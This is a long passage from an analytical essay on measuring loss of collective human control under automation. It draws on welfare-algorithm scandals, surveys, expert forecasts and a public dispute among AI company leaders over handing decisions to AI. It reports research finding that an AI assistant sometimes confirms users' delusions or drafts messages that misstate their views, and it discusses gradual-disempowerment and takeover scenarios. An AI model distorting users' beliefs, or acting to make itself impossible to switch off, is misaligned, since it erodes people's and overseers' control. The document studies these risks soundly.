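Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who headed the agency's policy unit, said he had unsuccessfully advised against these decision trees, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*. It is unclear exactly when he gave this advice. Claimants sued in April 2015. That August, 22 months after the launch, the agency's director switched off automatic fraud decisions after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often. The agency took two more years to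 review the old cases, and by August 2017 it was refunding more than $20.8 million, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

### Which indicator would have warned first?

Nobody tracked the three indicators before the scandals broke, but the inquiries and court records let us estimate roughly what they would have shown.

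| | Decisions with an accountable human | Contestability | Exit cost | First warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Fell sharply during 2016 | Appeals succeeded, but the rule stayed | High | Accountable humans |
| Dutch benefits | High on paper | Objections slow, and courts upheld the rule | High | Contestability, weakly |
| MiDAS | About 85% on paper | Appeals backlog grew | High | Contestability |

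Measuring the share of decisions with an accountable human would have given a clear warning only in the Robodebt case. The number of notices there rose to about fifty times the number of files officers used to review, which no plausible increase in staff could explain. Even that warning would have come only months before the public outcry. In the other two cases, a simple count of human decisions would have been reassuring.

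A seeded-error test might not have helped either. If the testers had defined an error as a departure from the agency's own rules, Michigan's staff could have passed, because the rules themselves were wrong. An independent lawyer would have had to decide the correct outcome of each test case beforehand.

Measuring contestability would have been more useful. FOX 17 (2016) reports that more than 26,000 appeals were waiting in Michigan by April 2015, and that judges sided with the agency in only 21% of appeals that did not involve fraud. But case-level figures can mislead. In the Dutch case, parents lost in court because judges accepted the all-or-nothing rule, and those losses would have made the authority's decisions look sound. The delays in handling objections, which the Ombudsman had raised by 2015, were better evidence.

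Exit cost is much less informative, because people who need a state benefit can rarely get it anywhere else. Their exit cost would have been high under all three systems, but also at any well-run benefits office. The governments' own exit cost was more informative. The Australian budget counted on the savings from Robodebt, and the Dutch tax authority received €25 million for extra checks on the understanding that it would recover the same sum every year by awarding fewer incorrect benefits. If either government had stopped, it would have had to find the money elsewhere.

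Michigan could switch off automatic fraud decisions quickly, but not the rest of MiDAS. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) said the system could not handle some kinds of suspected fraud in pandemic claims because nobody had programmed it to. Bridge Michigan puts the cost of replacing MiDAS at $78 million.

In all three cases, someone inside government raised the problem before outsiders forced a correction. The most useful indicator may therefore have been the age of the oldest unresolved warning, one of the measures of rule-level challenge. For Robodebt, it would have been about two years by the end of 2016, but outsiders could not have calculated it because the legal advice was confidential.

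These results probably make the indicators look better than they are. All three systems are famous because they failed, and the relevant warning in an old file is much easier to find once an inquiry has shown where to look. A fair test would also include systems that caused no scandal, to see how often the same readings turn out to be harmless.

It is also debatable whether the public as a whole lost control in these cases. Australian ministers had promised to crack down on welfare cheats. A second Dutch parliamentary inquiry into the affair, the House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), found that members of parliament and the press had whipped up concern about fraud, according to Dutch News. Many voters may have got roughly the policy they wanted. But the Australian Cabinet approved Robodebt without learning that it relied on averaging, and the Dutch parliament repeatedly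 received incomplete or late information. A parliament that doesn't know how a system works can't reliably correct it, even if it supports the system's goal.

### Automated services that work

Austria pays many parents family allowance without an application. Since 2015, the tax office has automatically received the details of each birth recorded by an Austrian registrar. It starts the payments if its records show that the family qualifies, and asks the parents for any missing information. Parents no longer have to fill in a form just after having a baby, and fewer should miss out because they did not know about the allowance.

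The public has kept control of this service in important ways. Parliament sets the amount and the conditions, and parents who think the office is wrong can still apply and appeal. But the share of payments considered by a person must have fallen, and parents cannot get the allowance from a competitor. Two of the three indicators would therefore have falsely indicated a loss of control.

The systems differ mainly in what happens when the data are incomplete. In Austria, parents get a question and, at worst, have to apply as they did before. Michigan treated silence as proof of fraud, and Australia made people disprove a debt. Errors in a system that pays people can still be serious, especially for families with unusual circumstances that the registers miss, but they don't usually leave people owing money they never received.

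The Dutch student grants system is a more mixed case. By 1986 it decided routine applications without human judgement, but a student who objected could still reach a person. The court's ruling on travel expenses showed that outsiders could also challenge the software's rules. Students' many complaints about the service helped lead to a reorganisation around 1996. The agency's successor later used a risk profile to choose which students to check for fraud, and in 2024 the government apologised because the profile had indirectly discriminated against students with a migration background.

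### What can be counted now?

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that agencies tell people when they automate decisions and let independent experts examine the rules and algorithms. Bovens and Zouridis had made similar proposals 21 years earlier. Several governments now publish lists of their algorithms or AI systems, but these lists do not show what share of decisions still has an accountable human.

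Sweden has come closer than most countries to examining the decisions themselves. In 2020 its National Audit Office studied automated decisions on parental benefit, income tax and learner driver permits. It found that automation had made decisions faster and more uniform, but that agencies did too little to check for errors and fraud. These three services could be a starting point for later comparisons, but a single audit of them can't show a trend or represent the whole government.

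In February 2024 the United Kingdom began requiring central government departments to publish records of certain algorithmic tools. By January 2025 there were only 33 records, according to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee. The Dutch register is much larger, but it also has large gaps. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 public organisations about their AI and learned of 433 systems. Only 5% of these, or about 22, were in the register. If the organisations registered the rest, the number of their AI systems listed would rise about twentyfold without any change in their use of AI.

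The United States publishes an annual inventory of federal AI uses, which grew from about 700 entries for 2023 to over 1,700 in the version published in December 2024. Some of the increase is real, but agencies also received new reporting instructions between the two versions. The inventory omits intelligence agencies and most military uses. It also counts uses rather than decisions, so a tool that helps ten employees search documents and one that screens a million claims can each appear as a single entry.

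Generative AI is spreading quickly in government. In July 2025, the US Government Accountability Office reported that the number of generative AI uses at 11 federal agencies had risen from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. The next month, the federal government announced deals that let agencies use ChatGPT and Claude for $1. In Britain, 20,000 civil servants tried Microsoft's AI assistant for three months and estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day.

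Most of these tools draft, search and summarise, so they may change decisions without automating any. If an official reads an AI summary of a claimant's file and then refuses the claim, the records show an ordinary human decision. The British government has also built a tool that sorts public responses to consultations, and first used it in 2025 on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. If such a tool left out an unusual objection, ministers might never learn of it.

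Existing data cannot yet show a national trend in the share of government decisions with an accountable human. To calculate that share, an agency would need to count all its decisions of a given kind, including those made without software, and use the same definitions each year. The Swedish audit, the British and Dutch registers and the American inventory do not provide such a series. Some agencies have years of appeal figures that bear on contestability, but these rarely separate automated decisions from others. Bovens and Zouridis' history makes it very likely that the human share has fallen since the 1960s in offices that process millions of similar cases. Because nobody recorded the starting point, we don't know how far it fell or whether generative AI has sped up the decline.

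## Do people notice when collective control falls?

Surveys go back much further than any register of government algorithms. Since the early 1980s, interviewers in many countries have asked people how much control they feel they have, and American pollsters have asked people about their say in politics since 1952. If people could sense a loss of collective control, their answers would be a cheap way to track it. But people can report only what they notice, and they may not notice, for example, agenda control, which hides options from the people who decide.

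### My life and my government

A survey can ask people how much control they have over their own lives, or how much say people like them have over the government. The two answers can move in opposite directions. For example, in 1959 a traveller in Ithaca who had just bought a car could have reported more control over their own life and less say over the trains.

The longest international series on personal control comes from the World Values Survey, a set of national surveys that researchers repeat every few years. Its seventh round covered 58 countries between 2017 and 2022, according to Exploring the Problem Space's *Who feels free* (2022). Interviewers ask people to rate, from 1 to 10, "how much freedom of choice and control you feel you have" over how their lives turn out.

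| Survey round | Valid answers | Answered 1 to 3 | Answered 8 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981–84 | 12,911 | 9% | 47% |
| 1990–94 | 21,843 | 10% | 44% |
| 1995–98 | 67,830 | 14% | 41% |
| 2010–14 | 88,117 | 7% | 47% |

The shares are calculated from answer counts in the catalogue of the International Household Survey Network (IHSN). The first row uses the page *How much freedom of choice and control (V66)*, the last uses *How much freedom of choice and control over own life (V55)*, and the middle rows use two similar pages. IHSN warns that such counts do not describe whole populations. The set of countries surveyed also changed from round to round. The dip in the 1990s probably reflects the survey's expansion into former communist countries, where many people reported little control.

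A fairer comparison uses the same countries each time. According to the World Database of Happiness, the political scientist Ronald Inglehart and colleagues did this in 2008 for 52 countries that each had surveys at least ten years apart between 1981 and 2007. They concluded that people had come to feel freer as their countries grew richer, more democratic and more tolerant.

The question combines choice and control in one rating, so someone with more options and less influence cannot report both. The answers also correlate closely with life satisfaction. In *The Freedom to Be Happy*, an anonymous analysis of 637,215 answers, average life satisfaction rises from 4.8 out of 10 among people who report the least control to 7.9 among those who report the most. Felt control predicts satisfaction better than health or income does, but a cheerful temperament could raise people's ratings of both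 control and satisfaction.

Since 1952 the American National Election Studies has asked people whether they agree that "people like me don't have any say about what the government does". The share who agreed rose from just over a quarter in 1960 to about two-fifths in 1968. In late 2023 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, asked people in 30 countries whether their political system lets people like them have a say. About 30% answered above the midpoint of the scale, much the same share as in a smaller group of countries in 2021.

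By comparison, 76% of the World Values Survey's respondents in 2010–14 answered above the midpoint when asked about control over their own lives. People can feel in charge of their lives and still feel ignored by their government. But the two surveys covered different countries in different years, and the gap between the answers may always have existed. To show that the gap is growing, researchers would need to ask both questions of comparable samples in the same countries over many years.

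Even if the gap widened, ordinary politics could be the cause. The American rise in the 1960s came during the Vietnam War and the struggle over civil rights, when computers made few decisions about anyone. People whose party has just lost an election also tend to report having less say than those whose party won, although the same rules apply to both.

The closest evidence on automation concerns factory robots. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) studied voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015 and found that people whose likely occupations were more exposed to robots were more inclined to support the radical right. The study links robots to political discontent through people's jobs, but it does not show that anyone felt they had less say because software had taken over an institution's decisions.

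### What people hand over to a chatbot

Survey answers depend on what people remember and are willing to tell an interviewer. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) instead analysed what people typed in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

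Sharma and colleagues define a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that they hold false beliefs about it, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. It is seldom possible to tell someone's values from a chat log, so the study mostly measures "disempowerment potential", meaning whether a conversation is of a kind that could lead to one of these outcomes. They compare this to a doctor who controls a patient's prescriptions and so could disempower the patient, though whether this happens depends on how the doctor acts.

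A small AI model first filtered out conversations where the problem hardly arises, such as most coding help. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation from "none" to "severe" on three scales. Anthropic gives the rates of severe cases:

| What the conversation could distort | Example of a severe case | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The assistant confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 1 in 1,300 |
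| Value judgements | A user trusts only the assistant's moral guidance | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | A user hands over decisions in many parts of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases were far more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations on each scale. At the rate for beliefs, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases daily. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those on software.

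These rates are rough. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is easy to achieve on a four-level scale. A rater that called every conversation "mild" would be within one level on all but the severe cases. The first filter also missed about a tenth of the moderate and severe cases, and Claude was in effect grading its own work.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. They used rated conversations because Anthropic keeps ordinary ones for only a limited time. Moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics cannot fully explain the increase.

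The rise could still come from a change in who gives ratings, or why. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations, of which 30 have disempowerment potential and 500 are complaints about basic mistakes. If a better model cuts the complaints to 200, the same 30 conversations rise from 3% to 4.3% of all ratings. Users may also have become more willing to discuss personal troubles. Sharma and colleagues could not separate these explanations.

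### Would they complain?

Users gave a thumbs up to conversations with disempowerment potential more often than to conversations in general. In these conversations, they usually asked what to do, or for a message to send, and accepted the answer without being pushed.

Ratings were lower than usual when a user appeared to have acted on the assistant's advice or adopted its value judgements. Some users had sent a partner or relative messages that Claude drafted, and then wrote things like "I should have listened to my intuition". But the researchers identified these cases partly by looking for regret, so low ratings are to be expected. Users who had taken on false beliefs and seemed to act on them still gave higher ratings than usual, and most of them kept those beliefs.

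Someone who gets an angry reply from a partner learns within hours that something is wrong. People who lose influence over an institution may get no such signal, or get it years later when they first try to change something. They may be more like the users who stayed satisfied because nothing had yet contradicted them.

Companies also use people's preferences to train their assistants, so the ratings could shape what users get next. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program that predicts which answers people will like, on 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. When the model chose the best of up to 32 replies, the share of disempowering ones changed little. This is better than the raw ratings might suggest, but selecting for what people like did not remove the problem.

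### From one user to an institution

We can't tell from the study whether people are losing collective control. Privacy limits restricted it to single conversations, and its definition deliberately excludes how much power a person has. A prisoner counts as empowered if they understand their situation and act on their own values, so all ten people in Cohen's locked room could get a perfect score. Sharma and colleagues accept that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without the kind they measured, and leave the narrowing of people's options to future work.

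One of their examples does connect the individual and collective levels. Someone who wants to protect a forest asks an AI system to draft a comment on a plan to clear it, and the draft misstates their view. How much such errors affect the final decision depends on their direction.

Suppose 10,000 people send comments on a plan, 5,200 against it and 4,800 for it. If AI drafts reverse the views of 5% of people on each side, 500 people are misrepresented, but opponents still lead by 5,180 to 4,820. If the drafts reverse the views of only 5% of opponents, 260 people are misrepresented, but supporters lead by 5,060 to 4,940. A study that measured only how many individuals were misrepresented would show an improvement in the second case, even though the comments no longer reflect the majority's view.

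To make a claim about an institution, researchers would need conversations involving people who run it or are trying to influence it. They would also need to know what those people would have done without the assistant, perhaps from a randomised trial like the one by Herdagdelen and colleagues, and whether the assistant mostly influenced them in one direction. They would then have to trace that influence into decisions and check whether anyone could reverse them. This last step matters because an institution can ignore comments even when they express everyone's views perfectly.

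### What experts expect

People who study AI for a living might notice a loss that the public misses. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks in three rounds between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers.

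One of the risks was "loss of human agency and autonomy", which covers people handing key decisions to AI systems, feeling disempowered and becoming less able to think for themselves. Of the experts, 127 claimed expertise in it. Assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are, it was not among the five most severe risks, so its average severity was at most 3.44 out of 5, the score of the fifth-placed risk. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from this risk by 2030 at between 5% and 10% if governments and companies took pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. A catastrophe could mean over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or the global collapse of democracy.

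The experts were more worried about AI concentrating power in a few hands. They gave that risk a severity of 3.47 and an 18% chance of catastrophe, or 11% with precautions. Both risks overlap with a loss of collective control, but neither matches it, because people can lose control together without any group gaining it.

The severity scale also suits sudden disasters better than a slow, comfortable loss of control. It covers ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial losses and damage to democratic norms. A society that stayed rich and kept holding elections while losing influence over its institutions might score low on all of them. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may find it easier to picture security threats than gradual social change. Five years is a short time for a gradual process. Even so, one expert expected this risk to be "highly neglected" in that period and feared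 that people would come to depend on AI systems too much to switch them off.

These numbers are forecasts, so they are not evidence that control has already fallen. They may also be too high. Studies have found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with strong forecasting records do, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried.

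### Making better use of what people report

People can become more satisfied while their collective control falls. Claimants might well be happier with the benefits office that paid nearly everyone who pressed its appeal button, and few would miss the public consultations until they wanted to challenge a rule. Settings can also mislead people, since pressing "Not interested" on YouTube may feel like control even though it prevents few unwanted recommendations.

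Discontent can also rise without any loss of control. If that office published its secret scoring formula, claimants would gain control, but they would probably also complain more because they could see what to object to.

Surveys would be more useful if they asked less about feelings and more about events. An interviewer could ask whether someone had tried to get a decision changed in the past year, whom they contacted and what happened. This would cover people who never filed an appeal and so don't appear in official records. Interviewers could also ask people who decided their case and whether they could challenge the rule behind it, then compare the answers with the agency's files. If most claimants believed an official had weighed their case when software had decided it, their confidence in the process would be poor evidence of control.

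Repeated surveys could also help separate the effects of automation from those of politics. Suppose some benefits offices adopt new software this year and similar offices adopt it two years later. An unpopular government would affect claimants' answers in both groups. But if claimants at the early offices were the first to report having less say, that would suggest the cause was the software or something else that changed with it. Researchers would still have to examine how the offices made decisions to find out whether claimants had lost influence or only felt that they had.

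## When is handing over decisions a loss of control?

Handing decisions to a machine can increase or reduce people's control, and counting those decisions does not show which. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* raises this objection to many proposed measures of disempowerment, which mostly track how much people use AI. If everyone used AI to write all their code, they would not necessarily have lost anything important, and many would be glad of the help.

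Anthropic said Claude already wrote over 90% of its codebase in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). That share could be the same whether engineers had gained or lost control. They may control more software than before if they decide what a program should do, test it and reject bad versions, but they control less if they accept whatever Claude writes because nobody on the team understands the program any longer.

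The post suggests supplementing usage figures by interviewing people who use AI in a particular kind of work. This would help, but the interviewer still needs to know what separates useful delegation from a loss of control, and people disagree about that.

### When delegation adds to control

People can achieve more by delegating than by doing everything themselves. A parliament that had to set every bus timetable would have little time for other work. Chin and colleagues therefore do not require people to control AI systems directly, as long as people can still set and reach the goals they care about. On this view, delegation extends people's control when they can set the aim, see the result and take back the authority they handed over.

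One example is the algorithm that ranks American patients waiting for a kidney from a dead donor. David Robinson's book *Voices in the Code* (2022) describes how doctors, patients and donors' families argued for about ten years over what it should take into account. An early proposal to maximise the years of life gained would have moved many kidneys from older to younger patients. After objections, the designers settled on a compromise, which took effect in December 2014 and gives priority to patients with the longest expected survival only when allocating the best fifth of kidneys.

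Patients had more say over this ranking rule than they would have over a surgeon's private judgement. Counting human decisions would still show a loss of control, because the ranking is automatic.

### Powers that exist only on paper

The opposing view is that people can often withdraw a mandate when they first grant it, but not later. For example, the British monarch can still legally refuse to approve a bill, but last did so in 1708. After three centuries of disuse, a monarch who tried to use this power would probably cause a crisis and lose.

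Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to have a similar effect with AI, because those who resist replacing people "will eventually be displaced by those who do not". Each organisation would still have the legal right to put people back in those roles, but would lose out to competitors if it did.

People could also lose control this way without suffering. According to Chin and colleagues, the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three forms of disempowerment in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*. In domination, AI systems exercise power over people. In incapacitation, they undermine people's power to get what they want. In disenfranchisement, they play the key role in determining humanity's future. Disenfranchised people might live very well, so their comfort would not show that they could still change that future.

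This argument is a forecast, and governments have sometimes taken back authority they had delegated. Australia ended Robodebt, and Michigan switched off automatic fraud decisions. But both acted only after years of harm, and officials in both places could still do without the automated step.

### Did people ever steer their institutions?

Some writers reply that humanity never had control and so cannot lose it, a view that Chin and colleagues attribute to Lee (2021). This view has considerable merit. Nobody voted for the Industrial Revolution, and few of the people who fought in the First World War had wanted it. Markets combine millions of small decisions into results that no one chose, as the Ithaca travellers discovered. If nobody was in control, AI would only replace one uncontrolled process with another, and the new one might produce better results.

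However, the reply treats humanity as a single group with a single level of control, when control is always relative to who has it and at what level. Humanity as a whole has never controlled its history, but kidney patients changed a formula and a court corrected the software for Dutch student grants, so these groups had specific control they could lose. When the monarch's veto declined, Parliament gained control and the monarch lost it. We therefore can't say whether people lost control without specifying which people.

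The sceptics are still right about many cases. If a group had little influence over an institution before the institution adopted AI, adopting it could not have reduced that influence much.

### Could AI help groups act together?

A more hopeful view is that AI will make collective control easier. Groups often fail to act because it takes so long to meet, read the documents and agree on a text. If AI could shorten a ten-year argument like the one over kidneys to one year, people could have a say in many more rules.

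The best-known experiment is the "Habermas Machine", which Michael Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Science* in 2024. Small groups of people in Britain discussed political questions as follows:

1. Each participant wrote down their own opinion.
2. A language model drafted several statements for the whole group.
3. A second model predicted how each participant would rank the drafts, and the system chose the one with the broadest predicted support.
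4. Participants criticised the chosen draft, and the system revised it.

Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups tended to be less divided afterwards. The advantage is modest, but a machine can mediate thousands of discussions at once.

The political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) argues in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* that deliberation by a citizens' assembly could slow work on the most capable AI systems. The assembly's members would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments.

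People who want to influence the public rather than consult it can use the same tools. David Altman (2026) writes in *The AI Democracy Dilemma* that political groups already use AI to draft ballot initiatives, gather signatures and persuade voters, and he warns that this undermines democracy. A neighbourhood association can now draft a ballot initiative in an afternoon, but a well-funded lobby can draft many more.

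The Habermas Machine experiment is also better evidence about agreement than about control. The researchers chose the questions, and no government had to act on the answers. Helping a group agree on a statement more easily improves its discussion, but it gives the members no more control if nothing changes as a result.

### The dispute among AI company leaders

In late 2026 the leaders of the largest AI companies argued publicly over whether people should ever hand decisions to superintelligent AI, which would be far more capable than any human. Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, had raised the subject in an October lecture at Harvard. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that Ball urged the audience to reject an industry assumption that machines will replace humans as the driving force behind society. Ball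 said people in the industry shared this assumption because they thought the change was inevitable, not because they agreed it was good.

*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) gives an example of this resignation. An unnamed employee of a large AI company expected a benevolent AI to rule people permanently. The employee did not prefer this outcome but thought it much better than everyone dying.

Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, cited people familiar with Anthropic's internal discussions in reporting that some employees believed humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. The argument for doing so is that once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing would be irrational, or even unethical.

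Mills also listed past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February Amodei had said of safety-critical decisions that "we really want to turn it over" to AI, but he had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote: "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said: "I want people to have the agency over the future." Neither Wang nor Altman named Anthropic. Anthropic replied that Amodei had often argued for human control of AI and that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

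Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that handing governance to AI would be "a terrible idea", according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026). He also compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), and argued that even if a central authority could decide more efficiently, that would not justify giving up self-determination.

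Amodei distinguished governing from completing a task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He said that more autonomy for AI is often desirable for such tasks and will save many lives (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). He added that it may make sense to slow or stop some uses to limit job losses, and to restrict how far AI can develop more powerful AI by itself. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Mustafa Suleyman, who leads AI at Microsoft, agreed with him about the slogans.

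Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times noted that Amodei's post did not address the earlier remarks. In early December, Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argued that it was reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supported a handover, and that other Anthropic leaders had been much more explicit. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, made a broader criticism that also applies to Amodei's rivals. Lovely argues that nobody voted for companies to build machines that replace people, and that nobody would if given the chance.

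The executives' stated positions are similar. Altman had also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" earlier that month, and all their companies sell products that automate more and more work. The main difficulty is that Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is much clearer for a car than for an institution. A passenger chooses the destination and will notice if the car goes somewhere else. Robodebt's software also only completed a task, calculating debts, but in effect it set the rules for about 433,000 people.

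Checking what people can still do after they delegate to a machine may therefore be more useful than asking whether it "governs". The checks are whether they can withdraw the mandate, whether they can predict what the system will do, and whether policy changes when they want something different.

### Can people withdraw the mandate?

A group can withdraw a mandate only if someone has the legal power to do so, the group can agree to use that power, and the organisation can still do the work without the system. The organisation must also be able to withstand the disadvantage of stopping while its rivals keep using such systems.

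Suppose five accountancy firms each have £100 million in revenue, and automation has cut each firm's costs from £106 million to £96 million. If one firm went back to using only human accountants, its £4 million profit would become a £6 million loss. If a law required all five to go back, they could keep their profits by raising prices 10%, provided clients still paid. The handover would then be reversible, at the clients' expense. An auditor should therefore ask separately whether one firm could reverse it alone and whether a government could make all of them do so.

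Weapons are a harder case because no government has authority over all the rivals. According to Mills, Amodei has argued that democracies might one day need weapons that operate without human control, if their enemies were already using them. A country that adopted them for this reason could legally retire them at any time, but might not dare to unless its enemies did too.

The best evidence that people can take back decisions they have handed over is that they have recently done so. A benefits agency could take routine decisions away from its software for a month in one randomly chosen district and measure the delays and errors. It would also be informative to find that nobody has the authority to order such a trial. Long delays or many errors would not by themselves prove a loss of control, because the most useful systems are also the hardest to give up.

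### Can people predict what the system will do?

People who cannot predict a system's behaviour cannot steer it, however many options it gives them. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* gives the example of an AI that hands you a remote control for the universe without telling you what the buttons do. Suppose the remote has eight buttons and each reliably produces a different future. By Klyubin's measure, it gives you 3 bits of empowerment, the same as it would if the buttons were labelled. But if you want one particular future, you have a one in eight chance of getting it on the first press.

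The post similarly argues that painters who can realise a particular vision control the result, while someone who prompts an image generator and picks from its output is closer to a curator. A commenter adds that a piano can make far fewer sounds than a computer, but it lets a player compose music that would be hard to work out by voice alone.

To turn this into a test, a researcher could show people 100 real cases and ask what the system decided in each. If the system approved 80 of them, someone who always guessed "approved" would score 80. A person who scored 86 would have gained 6 of the 20 points available above that baseline, or 30%. Repeating the test every year with new cases and similar people would show whether their understanding was declining. The test should include the legislators who set the system's aims, since they need to know what will happen if they change the rules. The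 researcher could ask them, for example, which claimants would gain if the income limit rose by 10%.

The test should concern the results people care about, not every step along the way. A weak chess player cannot predict a strong program's next move but can predict that it will win, and a taxi passenger doesn't need to know the route. A falling score could also mean that the system has started to account better for unusual cases.

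People can predict what will happen without controlling it, as a prisoner can know when the guard will lock the door. But a general decline in people's ability to predict would still be worrying. In July 2025 Altman described a future in which people rely on AI systems they can't really understand, according to The Washington Times (2025). He said that even without malice, society could "veer off in a sort of strange direction". The historian Yuval Noah Harari's biggest fear is similar. Castro quotes him as saying that within 5 to 20 years people may no longer understand finance, politics or science.

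### Does policy change when the public's aims change?

Political scientists call this responsiveness, and they have measured it for decades. The most widely cited study is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), in which Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a specific change in national policy. For each proposed change, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and among people at the 90th percentile of income, whom they used to represent economic elites. They also recorded which major interest groups were for or against the change and whether the government adopted it within four years.

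The table shows how much the estimated chance of adoption rises, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the lowest and highest levels of support:

| Whose support | Considered alone | With the other two held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Economic elites | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Average citizens often got what they wanted, but apparently because richer people wanted it too. Once Gilens and Page accounted for the preferences of richer people and interest groups, average citizens' support made almost no difference. Change was also hard to achieve, as the government adopted only about 43% of the proposals that 80% of the public favoured.

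Critics argue that the data cannot support such a strong conclusion. Middle-income and rich Americans mostly want the same things, which makes it hard to separate their influence. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017), in *When Do the Rich Win?*, found that majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the 1,779 proposals. The rich got their way on about 98 of these (53%) and middle-income Americans on about 87, a gap small enough to be chance. Omar Bashir (2015) used simulated data to show that Gilens and Page's method could greatly underestimate average citizens' influence. Peter Enns (2015) added that even when income groups differ in how much they support a policy, their support tends to rise and fall together, so politicians who follow one group will often follow the other.

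Gilens and Page replied that getting your way because someone powerful agrees with you is not influence. Collective control requires a group to achieve its goals reliably, and if average citizens succeed only while elites share their aims, they will lose when the elites want something else. But the critics are right that the study contains few clear disagreements between the two groups, so it probably can't show how much influence average citizens have.

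Newer studies suggest a less extreme picture. Persson and Sundell's *The Rich Have a Slight Edge* (2024) finds a small advantage for the rich in a comparison of European countries. Devin Caughey and Christopher Warshaw (2018) come closer to testing whether policy changes when opinion does, because they followed the American states from 1936 to 2014. States with more liberal publics later adopted more liberal policies, and states with more conservative publics adopted more conservative ones. The response was gradual, but it added up to large shifts over many years and grew stronger over the period.

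These disagreements make it hard to set a baseline for measuring AI's effect. If Gilens and Page are right, average citizens' separate influence was already close to zero by 2002 and could hardly fall further. A study that repeated their method in 2035 would then find no change for average citizens, even if AI systems had taken over much of the government's work. It might still find that elites had lost influence. If the critics are right, average citizens have more influence to lose, and the same method is more likely to detect a loss. And if responsiveness was still growing when governments adopted AI, a flat line afterwards could conceal a loss relative to the earlier trend.

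Responsiveness can also stay high for the wrong reason. If AI systems persuaded people to want what the government was already doing, opinion and policy would match. Researchers would need to check which changed first, and what had changed people's minds.

An agency could run a much narrower version of the test without waiting decades. When parliament changes a rule, the agency could count the days until its decisions follow the new rule and the people it treats wrongly in the meantime. This would show only whether the agency's decisions follow the law, not whether the law reflects what the public wants. On this measure, automation might well improve control, because updating one program can be faster than retraining thousands of clerks.

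## Can the indicators be combined into an early warning?

As of late 2026, nobody has a working early warning for a loss of collective control. Moon and Boudreaux wrote in April that no widely accepted metrics exist for tracking it. AHA Labs' *AI for Human Agency* (2026), the website of a new group that wants to build monitoring tools, describes the same gap. Many proposals exist, but most either list things to measure without measuring them or measure how much people use AI.

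### How far the proposals have got

Kulveit and colleagues suggest metrics for three areas:

- In the economy, they would track workers' share of national income, the share of major company decisions that AI systems mainly make, and how much money AI systems spend unsupervised.
- In culture, they would track how much widely consumed content comes mainly from AI, and how many people have close relationships with AI systems.
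- In politics, they would track how complex laws have become (as a sign of whether people can still understand them), what part AI plays in courts, policymaking and security, and how well democratic procedures still influence outcomes.

"Gradual Disempowerment" calls for research on how changes in the economy, culture and the state affect one another. It leaves open where the critical thresholds lie, and how to distinguish AI that extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence.

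Some of these metrics would be hard to interpret. Tax law was difficult to read long before AI, so its difficulty alone wouldn't be evidence of AI's influence. *Gradual Disempowerment Monthly Roundup #2*, by one of the paper's co-authors, reports that at least six AI or AI-assisted artists entered the Billboard charts within two months. But people wrote the lyrics for the biggest hits, so the measured share of AI-made music depends on how researchers classify songs with human-written lyrics.

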